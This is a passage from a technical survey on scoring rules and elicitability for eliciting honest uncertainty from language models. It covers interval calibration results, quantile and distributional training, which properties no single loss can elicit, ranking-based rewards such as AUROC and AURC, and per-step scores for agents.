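The Brier score for categories ignores distance too. Suppose a model forecasts which of eight ranges a number will fall in, and the outcome is range 4. One forecast gives a probability of 0.5 each to ranges 4 and 5, and another gives 0.5 each to ranges 4 and 8. The Brier score, calculated as half the sum of squared errors, is 0.25 for both. The CRPS, averaged over the seven boundaries between ranges, is 0.036 for the first and 0.143 for the second. Both scores are strictly proper, so they differ only in how much they penalize each kind of error.

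### How good stated intervals are without such training

Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models to state 90% intervals for the answers to 1,000 numeric questions drawn from news articles. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 earlier articles before responding.

Every model's intervals were too narrow to reach the 90% target. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, at 79.1% of the answers, and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 61.5%. Most models covered over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but under 65% of those above 100,000. Removing the 90% target from the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's coverage from 75.3% to 68.2%.

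The researchers scored the intervals on logarithms so that questions with huge answers would not dominate the average. The score remains proper for positive quantities. On this scale, an interval of 50 to 200 has a width of 1.39, and missing the outcome by a factor of two adds 13.9. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.32. Width alone would produce that score only if a typical interval's upper end were more than 1,000 times its lower end, so most of the score probably came from misses.

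Other models wrote fairly wide intervals that still missed too many answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals, for example, covered only 68% of the answers. Widening every interval by the same factor would raise coverage but would not help the model tell which questions need wider intervals. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their score as a reward for reinforcement learning, but they did not train a model on it.

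### Training a separate output

The simplest way to train a language model on pinball loss is to have it output numbers directly instead of writing them as text. Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, replaced the layer of Mistral-7B that produces token probabilities with one that outputs 200 quantiles. They fine-tuned the network to predict prices from descriptions of Amazon products, used cars and boats. The average pinball loss over 200 evenly spaced levels is close to half the CRPS.

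The predicted medians missed Amazon prices by 16.9% on average, compared with 20.8% for the same model trained on squared error. For used cars, the errors were 6.3% and 9.8%. Part of the gain may come from the choice of metric, since predicting the median tends to give lower absolute errors than predicting the mean.

Coverage alone is not enough to judge predicted quantiles. On Amazon products, the share of prices below each Mistral quantile differed from its nominal level by 4.2 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which looked up the prices of similar products in the training data, was off by 1 point. But its 95% intervals were on average 6.1 times as wide as the price, compared with 0.92 times for Mistral. On a skill score based on the CRPS, where higher is better, Mistral scored 0.75 and the simpler method 0.34.

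In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained probes, small networks that read a language model's internal state, and left the model itself unchanged. They gave Llama-2-7B sequences of numbers to continue and drew 100 continuations of each. They trained the probes to predict seven quantiles of those continuations before the model had written anything. On synthetic sequences, the probes' 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's own samples.

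The probe's calibration depended on its training data. On real sequences, such as airline passenger counts, its 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the samples when it had trained on other sequences from the same datasets. Coverage fell to 82.1% on datasets it had not trained on, and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on synthetic data.

The pinball loss trains a model to predict the quantiles of whatever distribution the training outcomes come from. Vedula and colleagues used real prices as outcomes, so their quantiles describe the market. Piskorz and colleagues instead trained a probe on the language model's own samples, and its quantiles describe what the model is likely to write. If the model is overconfident, an accurate probe will reproduce that overconfidence.

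In *From Critic to Confidence*, Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3 models to write estimates of the carbohydrates in a meal or the price of an appliance, with a reward that shrinks as the error grows. Their training algorithm, PPO, also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and they used this prediction as the measure of confidence. It separated good estimates from bad ones better than token probabilities or stated confidence did. However, the reward never scored the stated confidence, so the experiment does not show how well a model could learn to state it.

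### Training the stated distribution

In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did train the model's written report. Their model, GPT-OSS-20B, reads two versions of a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. It then writes eight probabilities, each for a different range of speedup or slowdown from the first version to the second. Good forecasts save time because programmers need to test only the most promising kernels on the chip.

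The researchers compared three rewards. The first is 1 if the range with the highest probability is correct. The second adds 1 minus the Brier score to this, and the third instead adds 1 minus the CRPS. Both combined rewards are strictly proper, since an honest distribution also gives the most likely range the highest probability. Because the model doesn't write the kernel, it can't raise its score by making the outcome easier to predict.

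The test covered 480 kernels that the model had not seen in training. In the table, "speedup recovered" is how close a search would come to the fastest kernel if it tested only the model's top-ranked candidates. "Forecast error" is the average distance between the measured speedup and the range the model rated most likely.

| Training reward | ECE | Speedup recovered | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
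| None (original model) | 0.441 | 82.9% | 0.64 |
| Correctness only | 0.410 | 81.6% | 0.76 |
| Correctness and CRPS | 0.416 | 81.8% | 0.74 |
| Correctness and Brier | 0.335 | 84.9% | 0.77 |

The Brier reward clearly improved calibration, lowering ECE by 0.106, whereas the original model's ECE varied by only about 0.01 between repeated runs. Even so, an ECE of 0.335 means the stated confidence is still far from the actual accuracy. The differences in speedup recovered are less certain, because the original model's result varied by almost 4 points between runs.

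In the original model, higher confidence mostly went with smaller forecast errors. Training on correctness alone lowered ECE slightly but largely removed this relationship, while training with the Brier reward strengthened it.

Khan and colleagues had expected the CRPS to produce the better ranking because it gives credit for near misses. It may not have done so because its penalties were too small relative to the correctness reward. In the eight-range example above, putting half the probability on the neighboring range is penalized by 0.25 under the Brier score and 0.036 under the CRPS, while the correctness reward is worth 1 in both cases. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ignoring distance improves a score. Testing this explanation would require giving the CRPS term a larger weight.

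Forecast error rose under all three rewards, which fits the theory. Each reward includes a bonus for naming the exact range, and a model gets that bonus most often by naming the most likely range. But the median minimizes the average distance to the outcome, and it can lie in a different range.

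## Quantities that no single loss can elicit

Squared error rewards a model for reporting the mean, and pinball loss rewards it for reporting a quantile. No loss does the same for the variance of a forecast, or for a single number for how sure the model is of its best answer.

Statisticians call any feature of a probability distribution a property. A property is elicitable if there is a single loss whose expected value, under every distribution, is lowest only when the reported value equals the true one. The loss can depend only on the report and the outcome, because nobody observes the distribution.

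### The level set test

In his 1985 doctoral thesis, Kent Osband found that if two distributions share a value of an elicitable property, every mixture of them must have that value too. A mixture draws the outcome from one of the two distributions, chosen by tossing a (possibly biased) coin.

The proof takes only a few lines, and Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, gives it in full. Suppose a loss elicits the property, and distributions A and B both have the value t. Let the mixture draw from A with probability w and from B otherwise. For any report r,

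expected loss under the mixture = w × expected loss under A + (1 − w) × expected loss under B.

Reporting t minimizes both terms on the right, so it also minimizes their sum. Therefore t is a best report for the mixture, and since the loss elicits the property, t must be the mixture's true value.

Elicitable properties have convex level sets. A level set is the set of distributions that share a value of the property, and it is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The mean has convex level sets. For example, any mixture of two distributions with a mean of 4 also has a mean of 4.

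No single loss can elicit variance. Suppose one parcel is certain to arrive in 2 days and another is certain to arrive in 6, so each arrival time has a variance of 0. If a fair coin decides which parcel someone gets, the mean arrival time is 4 days and the actual time is always 2 days away from it, so the variance is 4. A loss that made 0 the best report for each parcel would also make 0 a best report for the coin flip, where the correct report is 4.

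### Confidence without an answer

For the same reason, no loss can elicit the probability of the most likely answer by itself. Frongillo and Kash (2018) call this probability the modal mass in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*. Suppose one model gives a question's two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The most likely answer has a probability of 0.6 in both cases, but an equal mixture of the two gives each option 0.5.

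The problem goes away when the model also names its answer. "60%" alone could refer to either option, so knowing which option is correct does not show whether the report was good. "A, 60%" gives a probability that A is correct, which a strictly proper rule such as the Brier score can elicit. The pair of answer and confidence is therefore elicitable. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, use this pair as the report throughout their experiments on language models.

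A model can still state its confidence before it answers, as long as the developer scores that confidence against the grade of the answer that follows rather than against the correct option alone.

### Asking for more

A developer can recover variance in a similar way, because it equals the mean of y² minus the square of the mean of y, and both means are elicitable. The developer can ask for a mean m and a second moment s, score them with (m − y)² + (s − y²)², and compute the variance as s − m². For the parcels, m is 4 and s is (4 + 36)/2 = 20, which gives a variance of 20 − 16 = 4.

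Expected shortfall, a measure of financial risk, is a harder case. It is the average over, say, the worst tenth of outcomes. Value at risk, the most common measure, is a quantile, so it marks where the worst tenth begins but doesn't measure how bad the outcomes are within it. In 2012 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision was considering a switch from value at risk to expected shortfall, but the statistician Tilmann Gneiting had shown in 2011 that expected shortfall is not elicitable.

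No single loss can elicit expected shortfall, because two distributions can have the same expected shortfall while their mixture has a different one. For example, a repair bill that is certain to be $400 has an expected shortfall of $400 at the 10% level. A bill that is $800 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing has the same expected shortfall, because half of its worst tenth is $800 and the other half is zero. In an equal mixture of the two, the bill is $800 with probability 0.025 and $400 with probability 0.5, so the worst tenth averages (0.025 × 800 + 0.075 × 400)/0.1 = $500.

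Ziegel extended the negative result to a family of risk measures built from expected shortfall, in which only the mean is elicitable. In an early version of their work, Frongillo and Kash conjectured that asking for more numbers makes a quantity elicitable only when, as with variance, the numbers can be converted into ones that are each elicitable. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, disproved this by showing that the quantile and the expected shortfall are, under mild conditions, elicitable as a pair, although no such conversion exists.

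Frongillo and Kash then found a construction that covers variance, confidence and expected shortfall alike. Each of these is, up to a simple conversion, the smallest expected value of some cost X that depends on a second report a:

- For variance, a is a guess at the outcome and X is (y − a)². The best guess is the mean.
- For confidence, a is an answer and X is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The smallest expected value is one minus the probability of the likeliest answer.
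- For expected shortfall at the 10% level, a is a threshold and X is a plus ten times the amount by which the bill exceeds a. The best threshold is the 0.9-quantile.

Take a curve H that always rises but bends downwards, and write h for its slope. The loss for reporting r and a is

H(r) + h(r)(X − r).

This loss is the height at X of the tangent to the curve at r, much as in the construction of proper scoring rules. The tangent lies above the curve everywhere except at r. So for any a, the expected loss is smallest when r is the expected value of X, and it then equals the height of the curve at that value. Because the curve rises, the best a is the one with the smallest expected X, so minimizing the expected loss makes both a and r honest reports.

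With H(r) = −e^(−r), the loss for a mean m and a variance v becomes e^(−v)((y − m)² − v − 1). For the mixed parcels and an honest mean of 4, the expected loss is 3 for a reported variance of 0, −0.018 for the honest variance of 4, and −0.0007 for a variance of 9. The honest variance has the lowest expected loss of the three, but this choice of H penalizes understating the variance far more than overstating it. The predictive model choice criterion from the previous section also uses a reported mean and variance, and it rewards a variance of zero only because it combines them badly.

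### How many numbers it takes

Frongillo and Kash define the elicitation complexity of a property as the smallest number of reports that a single loss can elicit together and that determine the property. Variance, expected shortfall and bare confidence all have a complexity of 2.

A quantity that fails the level set test can sometimes still be computed from one elicited number. The square of the mean fails the test because it is 1 both when the outcome is certain to be −1 and when it is certain to be 1, but 0 for an equal mixture of those two distributions. A developer can still elicit the mean and square it, so the squared mean has elicitation complexity 1.

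The definition also needs a restriction, because one real number has infinitely many digits and could encode an entire distribution, which would give every property a complexity of 1. Frongillo and Kash mostly require the reports to be identifiable, meaning that the true report is the only one that satisfies a given equation in expected values. The mean, for example, is the only r for which the expected value of y − r is zero. If every reported number instead had to be elicitable on its own, bare confidence over n possible answers would need n − 1 numbers rather than 2.

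Entropy, a common measure of how spread out a model's probabilities are, has the highest possible complexity. For n possible answers, eliciting it takes n − 1 numbers, which is enough to report the whole distribution.

A loss can elicit the variance directly if it uses two independent outcomes from the same distribution instead of one. Half the squared difference between the outcomes averages to the variance, so the loss can be the squared error between the reported number and that quantity. Frongillo and Kash give a similar result for the collision probability, the chance that two draws give the same answer. With n possible answers, eliciting it requires the model to report n − 1 numbers if each report is scored against one outcome, but only one number if each is scored against two.

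| Quantity | Elicitable alone? | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or quantile | Yes | The quantity itself |
| Variance | No | Mean and variance |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | No | The answer and its probability |
| Expected shortfall | No | Quantile and expected shortfall |
| Entropy over n answers | No | n − 1 probabilities |
| Mode of a continuous quantity | No | No finite list of identifiable reports is enough |

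### Passing the test and failing anyway

Brehmer and Gneiting note that, under certain regularity conditions, if a property is a single real number and passes the level set test, then some loss elicits it. The mode of a continuous quantity, the point where its probability density is highest, is an exception. It passes the test, because if two densities both peak at 10, so does any mixture of them, but no loss elicits it.

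If a parcel usually arrives around day 10, with a peak probability density of 0.1 per day, adding a 0.1% chance that it arrives in one particular minute of day 30 moves the mode to day 30. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the density in that minute is at least 0.001 × 1,440 = 1.44 per day. For a loss with a limited range, the expected loss of any report hardly changes, because the addition affects only one parcel in a thousand. Shrinking both the chance and the time window can make this change as small as one likes while keeping the mode at day 30. If such a loss favored day 10 before, it still favors day 10, even though the mode is now day 30.

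*Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching, 2021) shows that no loss elicits the mode, even if every density is continuous and has a single peak. Asking for more numbers and computing the mode from them doesn't help if those numbers must be identifiable, because *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) proves that no finite number of them is enough. A developer can instead ask for the most likely interval of a fixed width, although Frongillo and Kash suspect that the loss for it is hard to optimize. These results don't apply to questions with a short list of possible answers, where the correctness-only reward elicits the most likely answer.

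Quantities that describe extremes also pass the test, but no single loss can elicit them. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) studies properties whose value for a mixture of two distributions is always the larger of the two distributions' values. Examples are the largest possible outcome and the extreme value index, which measures how slowly the chance of very large outcomes falls as their size increases.

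No single loss can elicit a distribution's largest possible outcome. Suppose that outcome is 10 for distribution A and 100 for distribution B. Any mixture that gives B some weight, however little, also has a largest possible outcome of 100. If a loss elicited this quantity, reporting 10 would have the lower expected loss under A, and reporting 100 would have the lower expected loss under B and every such mixture. But the difference between the two expected losses changes linearly as the weight on B rises from 0 to 1, so the two reports must tie at some weight in between, where the correct report is 100.

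Reporting the whole distribution doesn't fully solve this problem. Brehmer and Strokorb show that a forecast with a badly wrong tail can come arbitrarily close to the best expected score under a proper scoring rule. A developer who wants to know the worst that could happen is better off asking for a fixed quantile, such as the 99th percentile.

### Uncertainty about a probability

A forecaster who knows a coin is fair and one who knows nothing about it might both give it a 50% chance of heads. They could express the difference with a second-order distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of a probability. For the chance of heads, this distribution would put all its probability on 0.5 if the coin is known to be fair, but half on 0 and half on 1 if the coin is known to have either two heads or two tails.

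No loss on a single toss can elicit this distribution. If its mean is m, the coin lands heads with probability m, so the expected loss of any report R is

m × (loss of R if heads) + (1 − m) × (loss of R if tails).

The expected loss of a report depends on the coin only through its mean. Both coins have a mean of 0.5, so each report has the same expected loss for both. A loss therefore can't make one report the unique best for the fair coin and a different report the unique best for the other.

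Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, try to prove the stronger claim that such losses can't even be proper, which would require honest reports to be at least tied for best. Their theorem for classification covers nearly continuous losses that rank reports only by the average probability given to what happened. It also covers losses that sometimes prefer a report giving the outcome a lower average probability, if the penalties for different errors meet a further condition. They acknowledge that some losses fit neither description.

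The claim about the losses that rank by average probability is too strong. For a yes/no outcome, the Brier score of the reported distribution's mean is such a loss, and it is proper because an honest report has the right mean and no report can do better. But it ignores the distribution's spread, and no loss on such reported distributions can be strictly proper.

Many researchers have trained networks to output second-order distributions anyway, an approach called evidential deep learning. It is attractive because it takes less computation. *probly* (2026) explains that an evidential network needs one pass, whereas the usual alternatives need many passes through a network or several full training runs.

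A common version averages an ordinary loss over the reported distribution. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that this rewards false certainty. With the Brier score, the average works out to

(mean − outcome)² + variance of the reported distribution,

so any spread only adds to the loss. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the best report puts all its weight on 0.75. After 300 heads in 400 tosses, the best report is exactly the same.

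To prevent this collapse, developers often add a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from a uniform distribution. The developer's choice of λ then determines the spread of the best report, and the data affect only where the report is centered. For example, if the loss is the log score averaged over the tosses and λ is 0.1, the best report has the same spread after 3 heads in 4 tosses as after 300 heads in 400. In both cases, it is the spread that Bayesian updating from a uniform prior would give after ten tosses.

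*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses clicks to estimate how relevant search results are, treats evidential learning as a heuristic. It penalizes narrow distributions and stops training early to keep the uncertainty reports from collapsing. The reported uncertainty may be a useful signal, but its size has no guaranteed meaning.

Bengs and colleagues conclude that second-order uncertainty has to come from Bayesian reasoning with a prior. To learn it from a loss, they argue, one would need to observe the probabilities themselves, and no such data can exist. Repeated outcomes offer a partial way round. If two outcomes a₁ and a₂ are independent and share the same unknown probability p, their product averages to the mean of p². A developer can therefore ask for two numbers, m and s, and use the loss

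(m − a₁)² + (s − a₁a₂)².

The best m is the mean of p, the best s is the mean of p², and s − m² is the variance of p. This variance is 0 for the fair coin and 0.25 for the coin with two identical sides.

A developer can get such pairs from a language model by having it attempt the same question twice and grading both attempts. The model would report m and s beforehand, as a forecast of its own success rate. This wouldn't work for an election or anything else that happens only once.

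### Ranges of probabilities

A forecaster may have only a range of probabilities, such as a 50% to 70% chance of rain, and no second-order distribution over them. A loss can elicit an interval for a price because the price eventually becomes known, but a range for the probability of rain can't be scored the same way because nobody ever observes that probability.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, call a score for probability ranges proper if the honest range does at least as well on average as any other report under every probability in the range. They prove that a proper score must give all reports the same score for a given outcome. For example, a forecaster who knows nothing about the chance of rain would report 0% to 100%. This range includes both 0% and 100%, so no other report can score higher, whether or not it rains. If another forecaster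 is sure that the chance is 60%, reporting 60% must do at least as well on average as reporting 0% to 100%. But it can't score higher in either case, so the two reports must tie in both. The same argument applies to every other range that contains a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof assumes that the score depends only on the report and the outcome, and that honest reporting must be optimal under every probability in the range. Singh and colleagues relax both assumptions by having the person who will use the forecast tell the forecaster in advance about their rule for turning a range into a decision, such as averaging its ends or assuming the worst. The forecaster uses the same rule to compare possible reports, so it has a single expected score to maximize. However, if the forecaster knows the exact rule, a single well-chosen probability can often score as well as the full range.

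Their solution is to pick the rule at random after the forecaster reports. For example, the decision-maker could draw a weight between 0 and 1, use it to average the two ends of the range, and score the result with the Brier loss. Before reporting, the forecaster knows only that every weight is equally likely. Someone whose honest range is 50% to 70%, and who weighs the two ends in the same way, does best by reporting both ends correctly. Reporting a flat 60% instead adds 0.0033 to the expected loss.

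This works for a forecaster who already has a range in mind and agrees to judge reports by the decision-maker's rule. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work, and ordinary training would not meet their assumptions. If it rains on 60% of the days that look alike to a model, that frequency stays the same whatever weight the decision-maker draws. The expected loss is then lowest when both ends of the range are 60%, and a model that honestly reported a range of 50% to 70% would raise its expected loss by the same 0.0033.

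## Losses that elicit rankings and lists of answers

A model can also report its uncertainty without numbers, by ranking. It can rank the possible answers to one question from most to least likely. It can also rank different questions by how likely it is to answer each one correctly, so that a person knows which answers to check first. A suitable reward can elicit either ranking, but a reward that depends only on order gives the model no reason to state accurate probabilities.

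### Ordering the answers to one question

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model ranks them and earns 2 points if the correct answer is in first place, 1 if it is in second and 0 if it is in third. The honest order earns 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 points on average, more than any other:

| Order | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.3 |
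| A, C, B | 1.2 |
| B, A, C | 1.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.9 |
| B, C, A | 0.8 |
| C, B, A | 0.7 |

Any weights that decrease from each place to the next have the same effect. If a less likely answer is directly above a more likely one, swapping them raises the expected reward by the difference in weights times the difference in probabilities. Repeating such swaps puts any list in order from most to least likely, so this honest order has the highest expected reward.

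The weights 2, 1 and 0 count how many answers the model ranked below the correct one. A developer could therefore draw two of the answers at random and award 1 point if the higher-ranked one is correct, which gives on average a third of the reward from the weights. Ohio State University's *Eliciting a Ranking* uses this idea to learn people's preferences. Each participant ranks a list of options, and the experimenters then pick two at random and give the participant the higher-ranked one.

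If two places have equal weights, swapping the answers in them doesn't change the reward. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 give the correctness-only reward, which elicits only the most likely answer. Weights of 1, 1 and 0 elicit the two most likely answers, in either order.

When A and B each have a probability of 0.4, the orders A, B, C and B, A, C both have an expected score of 1.2, and both are honest. No scoring rule can make "A and B are exactly equally likely" the strictly best answer only when it is true. Expected scores change gradually with the probabilities, so if that answer scored strictly best when both probabilities were 0.4, it would also score best when A was very slightly more likely than B.

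A truthful ranking also doesn't show how much more probable one answer is than another. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 produce the same ranking as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

### Which fixed-choice reports a score can elicit

Three answers can be ranked in only six orders, so a ranking is one choice from a fixed set of reports. According to *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017), Lambert and Shoham studied such reports in 2009 and compared them to multiple-choice questions. Such a report must pass the level set test from the previous section to be elicitable, but passing does not guarantee that it is.

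A doctor might want a model to name appendicitis whenever its probability is above 50%, and otherwise to name the likelier of a kidney stone and an infection. Each of the three answers is correct for a convex set of distributions, but no score elicits answers that follow this rule. When appendicitis has a probability of exactly 50%, "appendicitis" must have the same expected score as "kidney stone" if a stone is likelier than an infection, and the same as "infection" if an infection is likelier. Differences in expected score are linear in the probabilities, so both ties hold for every distribution with appendicitis at 50%. "Kidney stone" and "infection" therefore tie with each other for all those distributions. By linearity, one of these two answers must then score at least as well as the other whenever appendicitis is below 50%, even when the condition it names is less likely. The doctor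 can avoid the problem by asking for all three probabilities and applying the rule afterwards.

*Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) gives the exact condition. If each distribution is a point on a map, the regions where each report is correct must form a power diagram. Each region of a power diagram has a reference point and a fixed allowance, and a location belongs to the region for which its squared distance to the reference point, minus the allowance, is smallest. The condition arises because expected scores are linear in the distribution and the boundary between two reports is the set of distributions where their expected scores tie. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) proves a general version of the result. Rankings meet the condition, as the weights above show.

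### Ordering different questions

AUROC, the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, rewards a model for ordering questions by success probability. If a model has a success probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.5 on another, it gets only the first right with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and only the second with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so it should give the first question higher confidence. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, state the general result that scores maximize AUROC when questions with a higher success probability always get higher scores.

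Distorting the confidences leaves AUROC unchanged as long as their order stays the same. In the first section's example of easy and hard questions, stating 2% on the easy ones and 1% on the hard ones gives the same AUROC as the honest 90% and 50%. The Brier score, however, worsens from 0.17 to 0.68.

An honest ranking, from most to least likely to be correct, does not always give the highest expected AUROC. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, gives an example with four linked questions. With probability 1/2 only the first two answers are correct, with probability 7/16 only the third is, and with probability 1/16 only the fourth is. The first two answers are the most likely to be correct, but ranking the third above them raises the expected AUROC from 0.65 to 0.69. This happens because AUROC divides by the number of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.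 There are four such pairs when the first two answers are correct and three otherwise, so each pair counts for more when the third answer is correct.

A developer can fix this by rewarding the number of correctly ordered pairs instead of the fraction. Byrne also proves that AUROC itself elicits the order if the outcomes are independent or the number of correct answers is known in advance.

### Training on risk and coverage

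Developers often rank answers by confidence so they can withhold the doubtful ones. Coverage is the share of answers above a confidence cutoff, and risk is the error rate among them. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better.

With four answers, AURC averages the error rates among the top one, top two, top three and all four. An error in first place adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, to the sum of these rates, while an error in last place adds only 1/4. These weights don't depend on which answers are correct, so ranking the answers honestly, from most to least likely to be correct, minimizes the expected AURC even when their outcomes are statistically dependent.

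*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns AURC into a training reward. The method ranks a batch of 1,536 responses by stated confidence and gives each rank a weight, which it adds to the reward if the response is correct and subtracts if the response is wrong. Plain AURC would penalize errors without rewarding correct answers.

A response with success probability p has an expected reward of its weight times (2p − 1). The batch's total expected reward is highest when confidence ranks the responses by their success probability. However, the training algorithm credits each response mainly with its own reward rather than its effect on the ranks of the others. If p is above 0.5, a response's own expected reward is highest when its confidence is the highest in the batch. If p is below 0.5, it is highest when its confidence is the lowest. This resembles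 the linear rule in *REHEARSE*, and could leave answers with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 tied at the highest confidence.

In practice, the reward improved the order. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, trained and tested on questions that require combining facts from several passages.

| Training reward | AURC | ECE | Accuracy of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% |
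| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% |
| Correctness and Brier | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% |
| Rank weights | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% |

The gap was smaller after training on mathematics, where AURC was 0.24 with rank weights and 0.26 with the Brier reward. Luo and colleagues also tested the models on medical exam questions, with a cutoff meant to give 75% accuracy. The rank-weighted model answered 3.0% of the questions with 78.9% accuracy, and the Brier-trained model answered 1.4% with 72.2% accuracy. Those percentages correspond to 30 correct out of 38 and 13 out of 18, which are too few answers to show a difference between the models.

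Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for choosing correctly which answers to withhold. That is true of calibration as ECE measures it, but a model that states its true success probability on every question also ranks the questions correctly. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) bounds an imperfect model's excess ranking error in terms of its excess loss under certain proper rules. The Brier-trained model fell well short of the ideal of stating true probabilities. On questions that the three trained models all answered correctly or all answered incorrectly, its average confidence was 0.45 for correct answers and 0.39 for wrong ones, compared with 0.89 and 0.52 for the rank-weighted model.

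### What pairs of answers can teach

AUROC jumps whenever two answers change places, which makes it hard to optimize directly. Developers often use a smoother pairwise loss instead. The logistic version takes a correct and a wrong answer, computes the correct one's score minus the wrong one's, d, and charges ln(1 + e^(−d)). For two questions with success probabilities p and p′, the expected loss is lowest when

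d = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p′/(1 − p′)),

the difference between their log-odds.

The logistic loss therefore identifies more than the order, but it leaves one constant undetermined. The best difference is 2.2 both for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 and for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, so the loss doesn't distinguish those pairs of reports. The model's overall accuracy is enough to determine the constant.

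Other pairwise losses can fail to recover the full ranking. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − d), so widening the gap d beyond 1 doesn't reduce it further. Gao and Zhou prove that minimizing it doesn't always maximize AUROC. For example, if three equally common kinds of question have success probabilities of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.8, the hinge loss is lowest when the first two have the same score.

*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a loss that penalizes a model unless its confidence in better attempts at a prompt exceeds its confidence in worse ones by a margin. The paper's justification is that training provides no true probability to aim for, but a proper scoring rule doesn't need one because it scores the reported confidence against the outcome. The loss also compares attempts only within a prompt, so it doesn't constrain how confidence is ordered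 across prompts. A model could state 90% and 80% for its attempts at a hard question, and 30% and 20% for its attempts at an easy one, without any penalty.

Training on pairs of confidence statements about the same answer would favor exaggeration if the developer always preferred the statement closer to the outcome. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, "90%" beats "70%" whenever the answer is correct, so it wins 70% of the comparisons. Weighting each comparison by the difference in Brier loss removes this incentive, because the loss for "90%" is 0.08 lower when the answer is correct but 0.32 higher when it is wrong.

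*LoVeC* (2025) compared training on preference pairs with training on a log-score reward for confidence statements in long texts. The model trained on the log score had more orderly probabilities over the confidence scale, but the two training algorithms also differed in other ways.

### Keeping the probabilities in long tasks

An agent that works through many steps can state its probability of eventual success after each one. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that AUROC and risk-coverage measures can't elicit these probabilities because the measures depend only on how the probabilities are ranked. Decisions such as when to hand a task to a person may depend on their actual values.

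Their alternative, the Trajectory Proper Score, applies a strictly proper rule S to the forecast at every step and adds up the results:

Σ wₜ S(qₜ, a),

where qₜ is the forecast at step t, a is 1 if the task eventually succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the weights wₜ are positive and fixed in advance. Given what the agent knows at a step, the honest probability has the best expected score for that step. The sum is therefore highest only if every forecast is honest.

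Scoring the average of the forecasts can reward dishonest forecasts. If an agent's chance of success rises from 0.5 at the first step to 0.9 at the second, its honest forecasts average 0.7. Stating 1.0 at the second step raises the average to 0.75, which has a lower expected Brier loss because it is closer to 0.9.

Raghu and colleagues tested the difference on 201 customer-service tasks with Gemma 4 31B, whose stated confidences clustered around 90%, 95% and 100%. When they rescaled the confidences to match the observed success rates, AUROC fell by only 0.010, but the log version of their score rose by 5.67. Before rescaling, the confidences scored 5.66 worse than always stating the overall success rate. Afterwards they scored 0.008 better, so even when correctly scaled they added almost no information beyond that rate.

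Tasks that hit a step limit have no known outcome. Of the 308 online shopping tasks analyzed, 145 hit the limit. When these are counted as failures, an honest forecast becomes the probability of succeeding within the limit. Counting them this way also raised the average score from −0.816 to −0.657, though the forecasts stayed the same.

### Several answers with a confidence each

A list can include probabilities too. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to write K different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is

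number of correct answers − average Brier loss over the K answers.

Because of the Brier term, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving each answer a confidence equal to its probability of being correct. An answer with probability p of being correct then adds p − p(1 − p)/K to the expected reward. This amount rises with p, so the best list contains the K most likely answers. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence adds nothing and takes the place of an answer that could be correct. Without the Brier term, the reward would still elicit the K most likely answers, but not their order.

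Each list in the experiments had three answers. The table compares the model trained to give lists with one trained to give a single answer and its confidence. The researchers sampled the single-answer model three times to make a list. Each cell shows the single-answer model's result first.

| Task | Correct answers per list | Accuracy of top answer | ECE of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% | 0.02 → 0.01 |
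| Questions with missing evidence | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% | 0.13 → 0.31 |
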